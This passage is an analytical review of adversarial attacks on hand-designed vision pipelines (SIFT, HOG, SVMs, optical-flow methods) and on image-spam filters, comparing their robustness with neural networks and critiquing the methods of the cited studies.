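Goodfellow was equally firm in a follow-up article for the same website, calling it a myth that deep learning is more vulnerable than other kinds of machine learning. He wrote that his team had produced adversarial examples for every model it had tested, including nearest neighbour, which gives an image the label of the most similar stored example. But he didn't say in the article how large the changes had to be for each model, so we can't conclude from it that the models were equally vulnerable.

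He also gave a reason why nobody had worried about this before. "Until recently, nearly any input could fool an object recognition model," he wrote, so researchers were more surprised when a model succeeded than when it failed. This could explain why hand-designed pipelines had escaped the same scrutiny. In 2011, the best of them did not include the correct label among its five guesses for about a quarter of ImageNet photographs.

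The reply also covers fooling images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave their digit classifiers random noise and counted an error whenever a classifier was more than 50% confident in any digit. The shallow softmax classifier made this error often, on 59.8% of the images, but a maxout network made it even more often, on 98.35%.

### What SIFT and HOG do to the argument

The skeptics didn't recommend linear classifiers on raw pixels, which, as Karpathy's experiment showed, can hardly recognize anything. In a hand-designed pipeline, the score is **w** · φ(**x**) + b, where φ(**x**) is the list of SIFT or HOG measurements. If the measurements change smoothly, a small change **η** to the pixels moves the score by about

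**w** · J(**x**)**η**

where J(**x**) records how strongly each measurement responds to each pixel. The linear argument still applies to the last stage, but the outcome now also depends on J(**x**), and so on whether the features absorb or magnify a faint pattern.

Pooling offers only limited protection. SIFT and HOG add up the edges in a small region. Random noise contributes weak edges in every direction, so it doesn't favour any, but an attacker can choose a pattern in which every pixel adds to the same direction.

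Contrast normalization can amplify an attacker's changes or suppress them. Suppose part of a photograph shows clear sky and all its pixels have the same value. An attacker raises two columns of pixels by one step, lowers the next two by one step, and repeats this pattern across the region, creating faint vertical stripes. HOG measures edges by comparing the pixels on either side of each point, so it measures a difference of two steps everywhere. Normalization then divides by the total edge strength in the area, which is tiny, so the result is much like that for bold stripes. In an area that already contains a strong edge, the total is large, and the same two-step difference has little effect.

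Designers can limit the first effect by adding a constant to the number they divide by. SIFT also blurs the image before measuring it, which would erase stripes this narrow, and its search for keypoints skips areas with very little contrast. An attacker would then need to use wider stripes or target a different part of the picture. We can't tell from the design alone whether enough exposed areas remain to change the final label.

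Quantization into visual words changes the argument more fundamentally. Suppose a photograph produces 2,000 SIFT descriptions, and each one adds the weight of its visual word, divided by 2,000, to the score. After a small change to the image, most descriptions keep the same nearest word and contribute the same amount as before. Only those almost halfway between two words can change the score. If there are 200 of these, the attacker can try to push each one towards whichever word has the more useful weight. Small changes can still add up, but over 200 descriptions instead of 150,528 pixel values, and a description's contribution changes only if it switches words.

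This probably makes a pipeline with visual words harder to attack than the linear formula implies. It also hides the gradient, but Karpathy argued that an attacker can still succeed by trying many small changes and keeping the ones that raise the score. He admitted that he hadn't seen anyone confirm this for classifiers without gradients. He also cited the study by Tatu and colleagues as evidence that HOG had the same problem, but they matched HOG descriptions without requiring the change to be invisible.

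Many hand-designed pipelines also used a nonlinear final classifier. The RBF network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested roughly indicates how an SVM based on similarity to stored examples might behave. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. A system that can decline to answer could use this low confidence to reject most of the altered images. But RBF units also tolerate very little natural variation, and attempts to build deep networks from similar units produced high error even on the training images.

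### A limit on how robust a linear classifier can be

The linear explanation shows how to attack a classifier but not whether better training could prevent the attack. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that for some tasks no amount of training would make a linear classifier robust.

They measured robustness as the length of the smallest change that switches a classifier's answer, averaged over all images. Suppose there are two equally common categories and the linear score has no constant term. Then

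average robustness ≤ ½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ + 2MR

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average images of the two categories, M is an upper limit on the length of an image, and R is the classifier's error rate.

An image's distance from the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by the length of **w**. If the classifier makes no errors, this distance averages ½**w** · (μ₁ − μ₂)/‖**w**‖ over both categories. The average can't exceed ½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖, half the distance between the two average images, and it reaches that value only if **w** points straight from one average image to the other. Averaging thousands of dog photographs and thousands of cat photographs would give two similar blurs, so a linear classifier that could tell dogs from cats would have to be fragile.

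Fawzi and colleagues calculated the limit for real images, scaling each one to a length of 1. For handwritten 4s and 5s, a perfect linear classifier could have an average robustness of at most 0.14. The average distance from one of these digits to the nearest example of the other was 0.72. For small photographs of airplanes and cars, the figures were 0.06 and 0.39.

They also constructed a task in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate for the wrong reason. Each image is a small square containing a vertical or horizontal line. Every pixel is very slightly brighter in the images with vertical lines and very slightly darker in those with horizontal lines. A person would go by the direction of the line, but a linear classifier can't, because the vertical lines in all the images together cover every pixel exactly once, and so do the horizontal lines. Without the difference in brightness,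 any weighted sum of the pixels would have the same average for both categories.

The classifier can still get every image right by adding up the brightness. In a 5-by-5 image with a brightness shift of 0.02 per pixel, a change of length 0.1 is enough to reverse its answer, while turning a vertical line into a horizontal one takes a change of length about 2.8.

Classifiers that can multiply pairs of pixels together have more freedom. For 2-by-2 images, Fawzi and colleagues gave a formula that multiplies the two pixels in each column and the two in each row, then subtracts the row products from the column products. It detects the direction of the line, and reversing its answer takes a change of about 0.71, however small the difference in brightness. Their limit for this family of quadratic classifiers depends on how differently pairs of pixels vary together in the two categories. The limit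 was 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs. Both values are larger than the distances between the categories, so the limit doesn't rule out a robust classifier, but it doesn't guarantee one either. In their tests on photographs, the more flexible SVMs were also easy to fool.

They concluded that classifiers are fragile when they are too inflexible for the task. They also proved that random noise must be larger than a worst-case change to fool a linear classifier, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

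These results favor hand-designed features more than the linear explanation does. HOG measures the direction of edges and ignores any brightness shift that is the same at every pixel, so a linear SVM on HOG features could solve the line task by using the lines, as a person would. A good set of features moves the averages of two categories further apart, which raises the limit for a linear classifier. But that limit, like an SVM's margin, applies to lists of features and not to pixels. Recognizing dogs also takes much more than telling vertical edges from horizontal ones.

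### Patterns that people cannot see

In the line task, the difference in brightness really does predict the category, so a classifier has no reason to ignore it just because people don't notice it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real image collections are full of such patterns, which they call non-robust features. These patterns are highly predictive but brittle, and people can't make sense of them. On this account, an attacker changes the classifier's answer by adding faint patterns that normally go with another category.

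*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes the main evidence, although its title disputes the conclusion. Ilyas and colleagues made training sets that kept only the non-robust patterns, which look like noise to a person, and classifiers trained on them still performed well. They also made training sets that kept only the robust patterns, such as clear edges and meaningful combinations of colours. Ordinary training on these sets produced classifiers with good robustness. The second result is hard to explain if fragility comes only from how networks are built, since changing only the training images reduced it.

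Haohan Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found something similar, according to Communications of the ACM. When they filtered the finest patterns out of images, the networks they tested became less accurate. Ilyas told the magazine that his group's results pointed to "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models".

This account supports the skeptics more than the linear explanation does. They had complained that nobody could say what a network had learned, and Ilyas and colleagues found that part of what it learns is invisible to people. The account also makes the tank story a more apt warning. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides non-robust features into two kinds. Some are accidents of how people collected the images and have nothing to do with the object, like the cloudy skies in the tank story, but people can't see them. The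 skeptics had worried about such accidents only in a form that a person would eventually notice. Other non-robust features look meaningless alone but are connected to patterns that people recognize. The paper argues that features of this second kind may be easier to interpret than adversarial examples make them appear.

On this account, hand-designed features could make a pipeline more robust but less accurate. SIFT and HOG keep only the information their designers chose to measure, so they discard some of the faint patterns a network could use. SIFT's blurring, for example, removes much of the finest detail. Losing these patterns could explain part of the networks' lead on ImageNet.

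But the final SVM learns its weights the same way as any other trained classifier. If some combination of HOG measurements is slightly but reliably larger in photographs of dogs, training will give it weight whether or not a person could see the difference. Hand-designed features limit which patterns the SVM can find, but they don't make it give more weight to the ones people use. If HOG preserves enough of the faint patterns, alterations made to fool a network should also fool a HOG pipeline more often than random noise of the same size does.

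## Controlled attacks on hand-designed features and simple classifiers

Computer security researchers were attacking simple classifiers almost ten years before Szegedy and colleagues published their attack on AlexNet. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the subject, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that the study of adversarial attacks began in 2014. They date it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter without making it hard to read.

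A linear spam filter adds up a weight for each word in the email. Suppose "pills" has a weight of +3, "free" has +2, and ordinary office words such as "invoice" have −1 each. An email containing "pills" and "free" scores 5, and the filter blocks anything above zero. If the spammer adds six office words at the bottom, the score falls to −1 and the email gets through. Goodfellow and colleagues later used the same arithmetic to explain attacks on images, though an image attacker changes every pixel slightly, while the spammer makes a few large changes.

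Readers can see the words added in the spam attacks, so these attacks gave researchers no reason to suspect that an invisible change to a photograph might fool a classifier. They did show that a classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to its accuracy against an opponent. The attacked classifiers were linear, like the SVM at the end of many hand-designed vision pipelines, so a vision researcher who read these papers in 2005 would have had more reason to worry about SVMs than about neural networks.

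People were already attacking some vision systems. In 2005 spammers began putting their messages inside attached images, where text filters couldn't read them. Defenders used software to extract the text, so spammers added noise to the images to defeat it. Defenders then trained classifiers on simple visual features of the images. Even earlier, Matsumoto and colleagues had fooled fingerprint readers with fake prints made of plastic-like materials. Biggio and Roli worked in this field and have an interest in showing that it came first, but their chronology is hard to dispute. A major machine learning conference held a workshop on learning against adversaries in 2007. Two years later, LeCun still had to argue for convolutional networks over SIFT.

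### Erasing the points that SIFT finds

Copyright enforcement gave people a reason to attack SIFT. A company that wants to find pirated pictures can store the SIFT descriptions of its own images in a database. To check a suspect picture, software finds the stored descriptions most similar to the picture's and scores each stored image by how many match. A pirate wants to alter a picture so that it looks the same but no longer matches the original.

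In 2009 Hsu, Lu and Pei proposed erasing keypoints, which are peaks or troughs in the difference between two blurred copies of the image. They added a small patch to the image that lowered the peak and raised the highest value next to it until the two were equal. Neither was then a unique peak, so the keypoint disappeared.

The apparent success of this attack alarmed Do, Kijak and colleagues, so they tried it on a realistic search system in *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT* (2010). Their database held 100,000 Flickr photographs and about 103 million SIFT descriptions. They attacked 1,000 of the photographs at seven strengths each and used the altered versions as queries, and the system returned the original photograph every time.

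The table shows what happened to the keypoints. Its last column converts the researchers' measure of image quality into a root-mean-square pixel change on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Images and strength of attack | Keypoints before | Deleted | Newly created | Keypoints after | Approximate pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 photographs, weakest | 1,034 | 149 | 109 | 994 | 0.7 steps |
| 1,000 photographs, strongest | 1,034 | 871 | 605 | 768 | 6 steps |
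| "Baboon" test image, strongest | 3,124 | 2,865 | 1,639 | 1,898 | 11 steps |

The strongest attack deleted 84% of the keypoints in an average photograph but created 605 new ones. Flattening one peak usually left another close by, typically at the same level of blur. SIFT describes a fairly wide region around each keypoint, so a keypoint that has moved slightly produces a similar description and still matches the original. Do and colleagues concluded that the attack mostly moved keypoints instead of removing them. Hsu and his co-authors had measured how much distortion was needed to delete a given share of the keypoints in three test images, but they had not counted the new ones.

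The attack was also easy to see. A change of 6 steps is more than three times the average Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool AlexNet, and it was concentrated in small patches around the keypoints. At the strongest setting, the attack could change a pixel by up to twelve times its original value.

### A better patch, and then a turned one

Do's group soon found an attack that worked. According to the abstract of *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems*, published the same year, removing keypoints while forging new ones could hide images from a search system with a database of 100,000 pictures. The abstract calls this "a very serious threat". The forged keypoints presumably helped because their descriptions did not resemble anything in the original.

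Part of the improvement came from a better way to spend the distortion. *Removal and injection of keypoints for SIFT-based copy-move counter-forensics* (2013) describes the new patch, which its inventors called "removal with minimum distortion". SIFT ignores any candidate keypoint whose contrast is below a threshold, so the attacker only has to reduce the contrast enough. The contrast D is a weighted sum of the surrounding pixels. If **g** is the list of weights and D* is a value just below the threshold, the attacker has to solve

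minimize ‖**ε**‖ subject to **g** · **ε** = D* − D

The solution is **ε** = (D* − D)**g**/‖**g**‖², so the shortest patch changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. Hsu's patch instead changed each pixel in inverse proportion to its weight, so it made its largest changes where they had the least effect.

For example, if two pixels have weights of 1 and 0.1 and the attacker needs to lower their weighted sum by 1, Hsu's method lowers the first pixel by 0.5 and the second by 5, a change with a length of about 5. The minimum-distortion patch lowers them by about 0.99 and 0.099, a change with a length of about 1.

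This is the attack on a linear classifier again, except that it limits the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel. By 2010, researchers were using this principle against the best-known hand-designed feature in computer vision, but they applied it to one keypoint at a time rather than to a system's final answer.

Two years later the same group attacked the step that makes SIFT tolerant of rotation, its choice of a dominant edge direction around each keypoint. If an attacker can change that direction, SIFT will describe a nearly unchanged patch as if it had been rotated. Doërr outlines the method from *Enlarging hacker's toolbox* in *Content Fingerprinting and Security*, a set of slides from the technology company Technicolor. The researchers collected many patches and trained an SVM to distinguish each orientation from another at a right angle to it. They then altered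 a patch by adding the pattern that moved it straight across the SVM's boundary between the two orientations. Changing the orientation by a quarter turn did the most damage.

Researchers disagreed about how visible such attacks had to be. The abstract of *Removal and injection of keypoints for SIFT-based copy-move counter-forensics* reports that recent studies had removed keypoints without much loss of quality. But the paper's introduction describes attacking SIFT as "not a trivial task" and reports that most attacks that erase keypoints noticeably degrade the picture.

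The same article also studies the use of SIFT to detect forgeries made by copying one part of a picture onto another. To remove keypoints, the program first blurs the image lightly, then covers each keypoint that remains with either a minimum-distortion patch or a similar-looking, keypoint-free piece of another image. It repeats these steps several times, partly because each round can accidentally create new keypoints. A textured image with no keypoints would look suspicious, so the attacker then puts harmless ones back. This is much more work than one pass of backpropagation through a network. Such methods still attracted people with practical aims. DEF CON's *Fooling Image Search Engine* (2018), for example, describes removing and injecting keypoints to get past image search.

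Some researchers still regard SIFT as a defense. *SIFT-Graph* (2025), which proposes using SIFT to protect networks, argues that SIFT's descriptions are relatively stable under small bounded changes as long as the keypoint stays near its original position. That condition is reasonable for random noise, which the paper uses to illustrate SIFT's stability, but it leaves out part of the threat from an attacker, who can target the keypoint itself or its orientation.

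All of these attacks target systems that find a particular image, which is easier than recognizing a dog. An altered picture still shares hundreds of descriptions with its original, and the original only has to score higher than unrelated pictures that match by chance. A classifier has to separate dogs from wolves, so changing a few measurements may be enough to reverse its answer. But many category-recognition systems measured SIFT on a regular grid, so they had no keypoints to erase. The copyright experiments therefore show that attackers can defeat SIFT's components, but not how small an attack on a SIFT classifier could be.

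### Following the gradient of an SVM

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) attacked the classifier, the other half of the hand-designed pipeline. The paper appeared at a European machine learning conference that year. Szegedy and colleagues put theirs online on 21 December, so Biggio's group was almost certainly first in print.

According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), earlier attacks had worked only on classifiers with a fairly simple boundary, such as linear ones. Biggio and colleagues wanted a method for any classifier whose score changes smoothly. Let g(**x**) be the score, with positive values for a malicious input such as a virus and negative values for a harmless one. Starting from a malicious input **x**₀, the attacker solves

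minimize g(**x**) subject to d(**x**, **x**₀) ≤ d_max

where d measures how much the attacker has changed and d_max is the limit. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest change that would produce a wrong label. Biggio and colleagues looked for the most confident mistake within a fixed limit, because a defender could stop an input that barely crosses the boundary by moving the boundary slightly.

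The attacker lowers g by repeatedly taking a small step against its gradient. For a linear SVM, the gradient is just the list of weights, **w**. For an SVM that measures similarity to stored examples, the score is

g(**x**) = Σ αᵢyᵢ k(**x**, **x**ᵢ) + b, with k(**x**, **x**ᵢ) = exp(−γ‖**x** − **x**ᵢ‖²)

Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious example and −1 for a harmless one, αᵢ is the weight that training gave the example, and γ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. The gradient of each similarity is

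∇k(**x**, **x**ᵢ) = −2γ exp(−γ‖**x** − **x**ᵢ‖²)(**x** − **x**ᵢ)

Each step therefore moves the input towards the harmless examples and away from the malicious ones. Nearby examples have the most influence. For a neural network, Biggio and colleagues used the chain rule to get the gradient, as backpropagation does. The same algorithm could then attack all three kinds of classifier.

The exponential can cause trouble for the attacker. If the input is far from every stored example, all the similarities are close to zero and so are their gradients, which leaves the search on flat ground with no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues dealt with this by adding a second term that rewards resemblance to known harmless examples:

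minimize g(**x**) − (λ/n) Σ k((**x** − **x**ᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n harmless examples, h sets how far each one's influence reaches, and λ sets how strong the reward is. A larger λ makes the search less likely to get stuck, but the attacker may have to change the input more. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a high λ can make an altered image unrecognizable. The flat areas are also a reason for caution about the low error rates that similarity-based classifiers sometimes have under attack, because a plain gradient search may have failed for lack of a slope to follow, even though a harmful change was close by.

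Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the attack on images of handwritten digits. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes a software library for such attacks, reproduces the experiment. A linear SVM learns to distinguish 3s from 7s from their pixels, and the attack then changes a 3 step by step until the SVM labels it a 7. According to the Montreal summary, the altered digit is still obviously a 3 to a person.

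The group's more serious test was on detectors of malicious PDF files. Deleting content from a PDF can break it, so the attack only added content. Biggio and colleagues report that the detectors were still easy to evade. An attacker who knew a detector's features and type of classifier, but not its weights, could collect similar data, train a substitute and attack that instead. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* describes this method as reliable. Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks also carry over between neural networks, which researchers now call transfer.

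By the end of 2013, tests had shown that an attacker could fool an SVM by following its gradient. The better mathematics behind SVMs, which led some skeptics of neural networks to prefer them, did not make them safe. But the digit SVM took raw pixels and the PDF detectors did not classify images, so neither test showed whether the attack would work through SIFT or HOG features, or against visual words, which hide the gradient.

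Attacking a classifier without a gradient is harder but still possible. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader et al., 2026) cites work by Hayes and Danezis, who fooled random forests, SVMs and nearest-neighbour classifiers using only the scores they returned. This supports Karpathy's guess that an attacker could succeed without gradients, although these classifiers also took raw pixels as input.

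### From a neural network to HOG

Hsain and colleagues tested hand-designed image features more directly. They altered images to fool one neural network, then gave them to classifiers that used HOG features. These classifiers lost a larger share of their accuracy than a second neural network, and the researchers concluded that HOG offers "no inherent defense". Their results support part of this conclusion, but not its most dramatic claim.

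They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels to 64 by 64. They computed the changes on VGG16, a convolutional network they had adapted to these photographs. In the main experiment, no pixel value could change by more than 4/255, or four levels on the 0 to 255 scale. They made one set of changes with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, and another with projected gradient descent, which takes several smaller steps and brings the image back within this limit after each one. None of the attacks used any information about HOG.

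For the HOG pipelines, the researchers converted the images to grey, which should have cancelled some of the attack wherever it pushed the colours in opposite directions. They then computed HOG features in eight ways and trained several classifiers on the unaltered images. The table shows the results for the setting that gave the HOG classifiers their highest accuracy.

| Classifier | Unaltered images | After one-step attack | After ten-step attack | Share of accuracy lost to one-step attack |
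|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOG, similarity-based SVM | 86.2% | 59.8% | 73.0% | 31% |
| HOG, three nearest neighbours | 71.6% | 59.7% | 65.2% | 17% |
| HOG, small neural network | 64.8% | 45.2% | 53.2% | 30% |
| HOG, linear SVM | 49.7% | 36.1% | 42.8% | 27% |
| HOG, decision tree | 41.2% | 20.2% | 24.7% | 51% |
| AlexNet, from pixels | 90% | about 77% | about 83% | 14% |

In the first row, HOG's best pipeline lost about twice as large a share of its accuracy as AlexNet. But HOG's starting accuracy of 86.2% is surprisingly high for these photographs, and several details in the paper suggest that the researchers measured accuracy on images the classifiers had already seen during training. They applied the attacks to the training set and trained the final classifiers on all the original images. They also list AlexNet's accuracy on unaltered images as 90%, which matches its stated training accuracy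 rather than the 84% it scored on test images.

The strongest sign comes from cross-validation, which means repeatedly training the classifier on some of the data and testing it on the rest. Hsain and colleagues cross-validated one of the eight HOG settings, so we can compare the results with their main figures for that setting.

| HOG classifier | Cross-validated, unaltered | Reported, unaltered | Reported, one-step attack |
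|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-based SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% |

The similarity-based SVM classified 74.3% of images correctly in the main experiment but only 33.4% of unseen images, so it had evidently memorized much of its training set. The nearest-neighbour classifier had an even simpler advantage, because it takes a vote among the three most similar stored images, and one vote is always correct when the image being classified is itself stored.

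After the attack, both classifiers scored about as well as they did on unseen images. The attack may therefore have done little more than make each picture different enough from the memorized copy that the classifier treated it as new. The classifiers would then have lost accuracy because they could no longer rely on memory, and we would learn little about how the pipeline handles a deliberately altered picture it has never seen. The well-known drop from 86.2% to 59.8% has the same problem, because it comes from the same kind of SVM.

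The linear SVM gives cleaner evidence because it scored almost the same on seen and unseen images, so memorization can't explain much of its fall from 42.0% to 27.4%. At double the budget, 8/255, its accuracy fell from 41.2% to 17.7%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. In the setting most favourable to HOG, it lost 13.6 percentage points, while AlexNet lost about 13. AlexNet started from a much higher accuracy, so its proportional loss was about half as large.

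Hsain and colleagues didn't compare their changes with random noise of the same size, as Szegedy and colleagues had for their digit networks, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the direction of the changes. HOG may have failed because it relies on some of the same faint patterns as VGG16, or because any faint texture disturbs its edge measurements.

One of their results hints at the second explanation. The one-step attack did more damage than the ten-step attack in all 32 combinations of simple classifier and HOG setting, although the ten-step attack was better at fooling VGG16. They suggest that the longer attack exploits details that are specific to VGG16 and that HOG doesn't preserve. This is plausible, and AlexNet showed the same pattern. But the one-step attack also changes nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, while the ten-step attack can change many of them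 by less. If HOG responds mainly to how much texture an attack adds, the one-step attack should do more damage for that reason alone.

Neither explanation gives much support to the skeptics' claim that hand-designed systems were safer. If the direction of the changes mattered, the HOG pipeline shares a weakness with a neural network. If it didn't, the pipeline failed under noise alone, of about four steps, which is worse in practice because a poor camera can produce noise without an attacker. In that case, an attacker who targeted HOG could probably do the same damage with a smaller change.

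HOG features withstood the attacks considerably better with larger blocks. When a block contains only one cell, contrast normalization can turn faint stripes in a patch of sky into strong measurements. A block of three cells by three is more likely to include a real edge, which keeps the stripes' measurements small by comparison. The larger blocks raised the similarity-based SVM's accuracy under attack from 31.0% to 59.8%. Under attack, the linear SVM kept 73% of its original accuracy with large blocks and 65% with small ones. The linear SVM's smaller improvement is probably a better measure of the effect of block size, because the large blocks also gave the similarity-based SVM five times as many measurements with which to memorize its training images.

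Hsain and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset and one source network, and didn't repeat the experiment with different random seeds. Differences of a few percentage points could therefore be due to chance. To check that the changes were hard to see, they also measured the cosine similarity between original and altered images, and their reported average of about 0.83 at the larger budget is oddly low. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional, and for a photograph of ordinary brightness a change of eight steps per pixel should leave it above 0.99. Either they computed the similarity on something other than the raw pixels, or the changes were larger than stated. Larger changes would weaken every comparison in the paper with experiments that used the same nominal budget.

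Other evidence on HOG is mixed. Hsain and colleagues report that Mohammed and colleagues directly attacked HOG classifiers for orthopedic disease and found them substantially vulnerable. They also describe a system by Siddique and colleagues that combined HOG and SIFT features to tell cats from dogs. It classified 81.06% of strongly attacked images correctly, compared with 70.38% for a VGG network. That result favours hand-designed features, but the system also processed each image at several levels of detail, an unusual design that may explain part of its advantage.

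### An exception in optical flow

Optical flow provides better evidence for the skeptics. The task is to estimate how far and in which direction each pixel has moved between consecutive video frames. Researchers had been designing methods for it by hand since at least 1981. Thomas Brox and Jitendra Malik developed one of these methods, LDOF.

In *Attacking Optical Flow*, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) compared five neural networks with two hand-designed methods. They trained a brightly patterned disc to make a network reverse the directions of motion it reported, then pasted it onto both frames. The disc was easy to see but covered only a small part of the picture, and an attacker could print one and put it on a wall.

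They first trained separate discs for each network, with full access to it. A disc covering 0.1% of the picture doubled FlowNetC's average error from 14.56 to 29.07 pixels, and one covering 4.8% raised it to 95.32. The same procedure hardly affected SpyNet, another neural network, whose error rose from 20.26 to 21.00 with the largest disc.

They then trained a single disc to fool two of the networks, FlowNet2 and PWC-Net, and tried it on all seven methods.

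| Method | Type | Error without disc | Error with disc | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | Network, single scale | 14.56 | 86.12 | +492% |
| FlowNet2 | Network, single scale | 11.90 | 36.13 | +203% |
| SpyNet | Network, coarse to fine | 20.26 | 20.39 | +1% |
| PWC-Net | Network, coarse to fine | 11.03 | 11.01 | 0% |
| Back2Future | Network, coarse to fine | 17.49 | 17.44 | 0% |
| EpicFlow | Hand-designed | 4.52 | 4.66 | +3% |
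| LDOF | Hand-designed | 9.20 | 9.17 | 0% |

"Single scale" here means networks that compress the picture into a small summary and then expand it into a map of motion. The disc's influence spreads during this process, and Ranjan and colleagues found that a disc covering about 0.5% of the picture could spoil the results across half of it. The coarse-to-fine networks first estimate motion in a shrunken picture and then refine that estimate in sharper versions, an approach taken from hand-designed methods.

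The hand-designed methods were also the most accurate in this test before the attack, so there was no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They might resist the disc because they look for the motion that makes each part of the first frame match the second. If the disc hasn't moved relative to the camera, it matches itself perfectly in place, so the correct motion estimate for it is zero. Its pattern, however strange, doesn't change the match between two views of a car on the other side of the picture.

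Still, the researchers did not train a disc against EpicFlow or LDOF. They had full access to each network when they made the individual discs, but they tested the hand-designed methods only with a disc designed for two networks. That disc also failed against PWC-Net, one of its two targets, so its failure against LDOF is fairly weak evidence that LDOF is robust. An attacker who studied LDOF might do better with a different pattern, such as regular stripes that match equally well in several places.

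*Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) gives some support to this suspicion. It traces the success of the discs to the aperture problem, which vision researchers knew about long before neural networks. When we watch a moving stripe through a small hole, we can see its motion across the stripe but not along it, so different motions look the same. Hand-designed methods face this ambiguity too, but their designers built in ways to resolve it, such as assuming that neighbouring pixels move together.

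Newer networks also largely resist this attack. *Detection Defenses* (2023) reports that RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer recognized a disc as a stationary object and assigned it zero motion, while FlowNetC was again the exception. The optical flow results therefore support the skeptics only in part. Some of the structure in hand-designed methods makes a system harder to attack with a small disc, but a network can have that structure too.

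### What would count as equally attackable

Biggio and Roli suggest comparing two systems by plotting each one's accuracy against the strength of the attack, rather than asking which one an attack can fool. The curves can cross, in which case the system that is more accurate on ordinary images becomes the less accurate one once the attack is strong enough. "Just as attackable" could then mean two systems lose the same share of their accuracy at every strength, as long as each faces an attack designed for it.

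If we accept the stated budgets, Hsain's figures give two points on such a curve for HOG with a linear SVM. The pipeline kept 65% of its accuracy when no pixel moved by more than four steps, and 43% when the limit was eight. An attack designed for a different system therefore halved the pipeline's accuracy at some limit between four and eight steps. An attack that used HOG's own gradients should not need a larger change, and might need a much smaller one. HOG was therefore not safe from changes a person could hardly see.

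The experiment doesn't establish that HOG was as easy to fool as a network. VGG16 fell from 98% to about 18% under the one-step attack and to about 1% under the ten-step attack, but those attacks were designed for VGG16. Comparing these results with HOG's would make HOG look more robust because it wasn't the target. AlexNet is the fairer comparison, since it wasn't the target either. But AlexNet is also a convolutional network, so one would expect it to share more weaknesses with VGG16 than HOG does. HOG nevertheless lost proportionally more than AlexNet, which is somewhat surprising and counts against the idea that HOG's design filters out attacks made for networks.

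Starting accuracy also matters. AlexNet still recognized about 77% of the attacked images, although these came from its training set, while the linear SVM on HOG features recognized at most 49.7% of the images before any attack. AlexNet was therefore the better choice for getting the most right answers under this particular attack. It could be the wrong choice against an opponent with full access, who might reduce its accuracy to almost nothing.

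Among these methods, SIFT has the strongest case for needing larger changes than a neural network does. Changes averaging 6 steps failed to hide any of 1,000 photographs from Do's first search system, while fewer than 2 steps were enough to make AlexNet misclassify photographs. Some of this difference is due to the task, since finding a copy of a picture is easier than identifying what it shows. Some is due to the attack, since Hsu's patch made its largest changes where they helped the attack least. These figures can't show how much is due to SIFT itself.

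## Attacks on vision systems in use

People who attack a working vision system don't usually need their changes to be invisible. A spammer's picture only has to stay readable, and someone avoiding a face detector may not mind if people notice the make-up. These attacks are therefore good evidence of whether people could get past hand-designed vision systems, but not of how small a change would have been enough.

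### Spam that only people could read

Hiding spam messages in attached pictures spread quickly after 2005. Out-Law's *Spam volumes rocket as images bypass filters says security firm* cites figures from the security firm IronPort showing that image spam grew from less than 1% of all spam in June 2005 to more than 12% a year later, and that 78% of it got through what IronPort called first- and second-generation filters. IronPort had a commercial reason to make older filters look bad, but the growth was real. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* reports that image spam rose from 10% to 35% of all spam during 2006.

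Defenders first stored a hash, a short code computed from the image, for each known spam picture. Spammers responded by adding a block of random pixels in a corner, which gave every copy a new hash. Defenders also extracted the text with optical character recognition (OCR) software. According to Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006), some spammers tried fonts that were hard for OCR to read, but seem to have given up because people couldn't read them either.

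Adding noise to the pictures worked better. Biggio and Roli point out that the noisy pictures resembled CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites were already using to keep out automated visitors because machines were worse than people at reading it.

Many mail servers used SpamAssassin, a free spam filter. Edge (2006), in *Fighting image spam*, noticed that new messages avoided SpamAssassin's existing rules against image spam, and inferred that spammers were testing messages on the filter before sending them. If so, their method was much like the trial and error that Karpathy later suggested for attacking classifiers without using gradients.

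*Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2007) measured how well this kind of attack worked. SpamAssassin scored each email with a list of if-then rules and, by default, labelled it as spam if the total passed 5 points. Its OCR rule added 3 points if it found a known spam word in an attached picture. The researchers took 1,779 real spam emails, replaced their pictures with one that the OCR rule always caught, and obscured its text in three ways and at ten strengths. They kept the changes weak enough that a person could still read every picture.

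With the distortions at full strength, the OCR rule caught none of the emails when the text and background had random colours or when thin lines cut through the letters. It still caught about 66% when the letters were out of line against a background of coloured shapes. In its best configuration, the whole filter caught between 75% and 90% of the emails even when the OCR rule failed, because other rules checked things like the sender's address. With the original pictures, the filter caught over 80% without OCR, which added only 6 percentage points.

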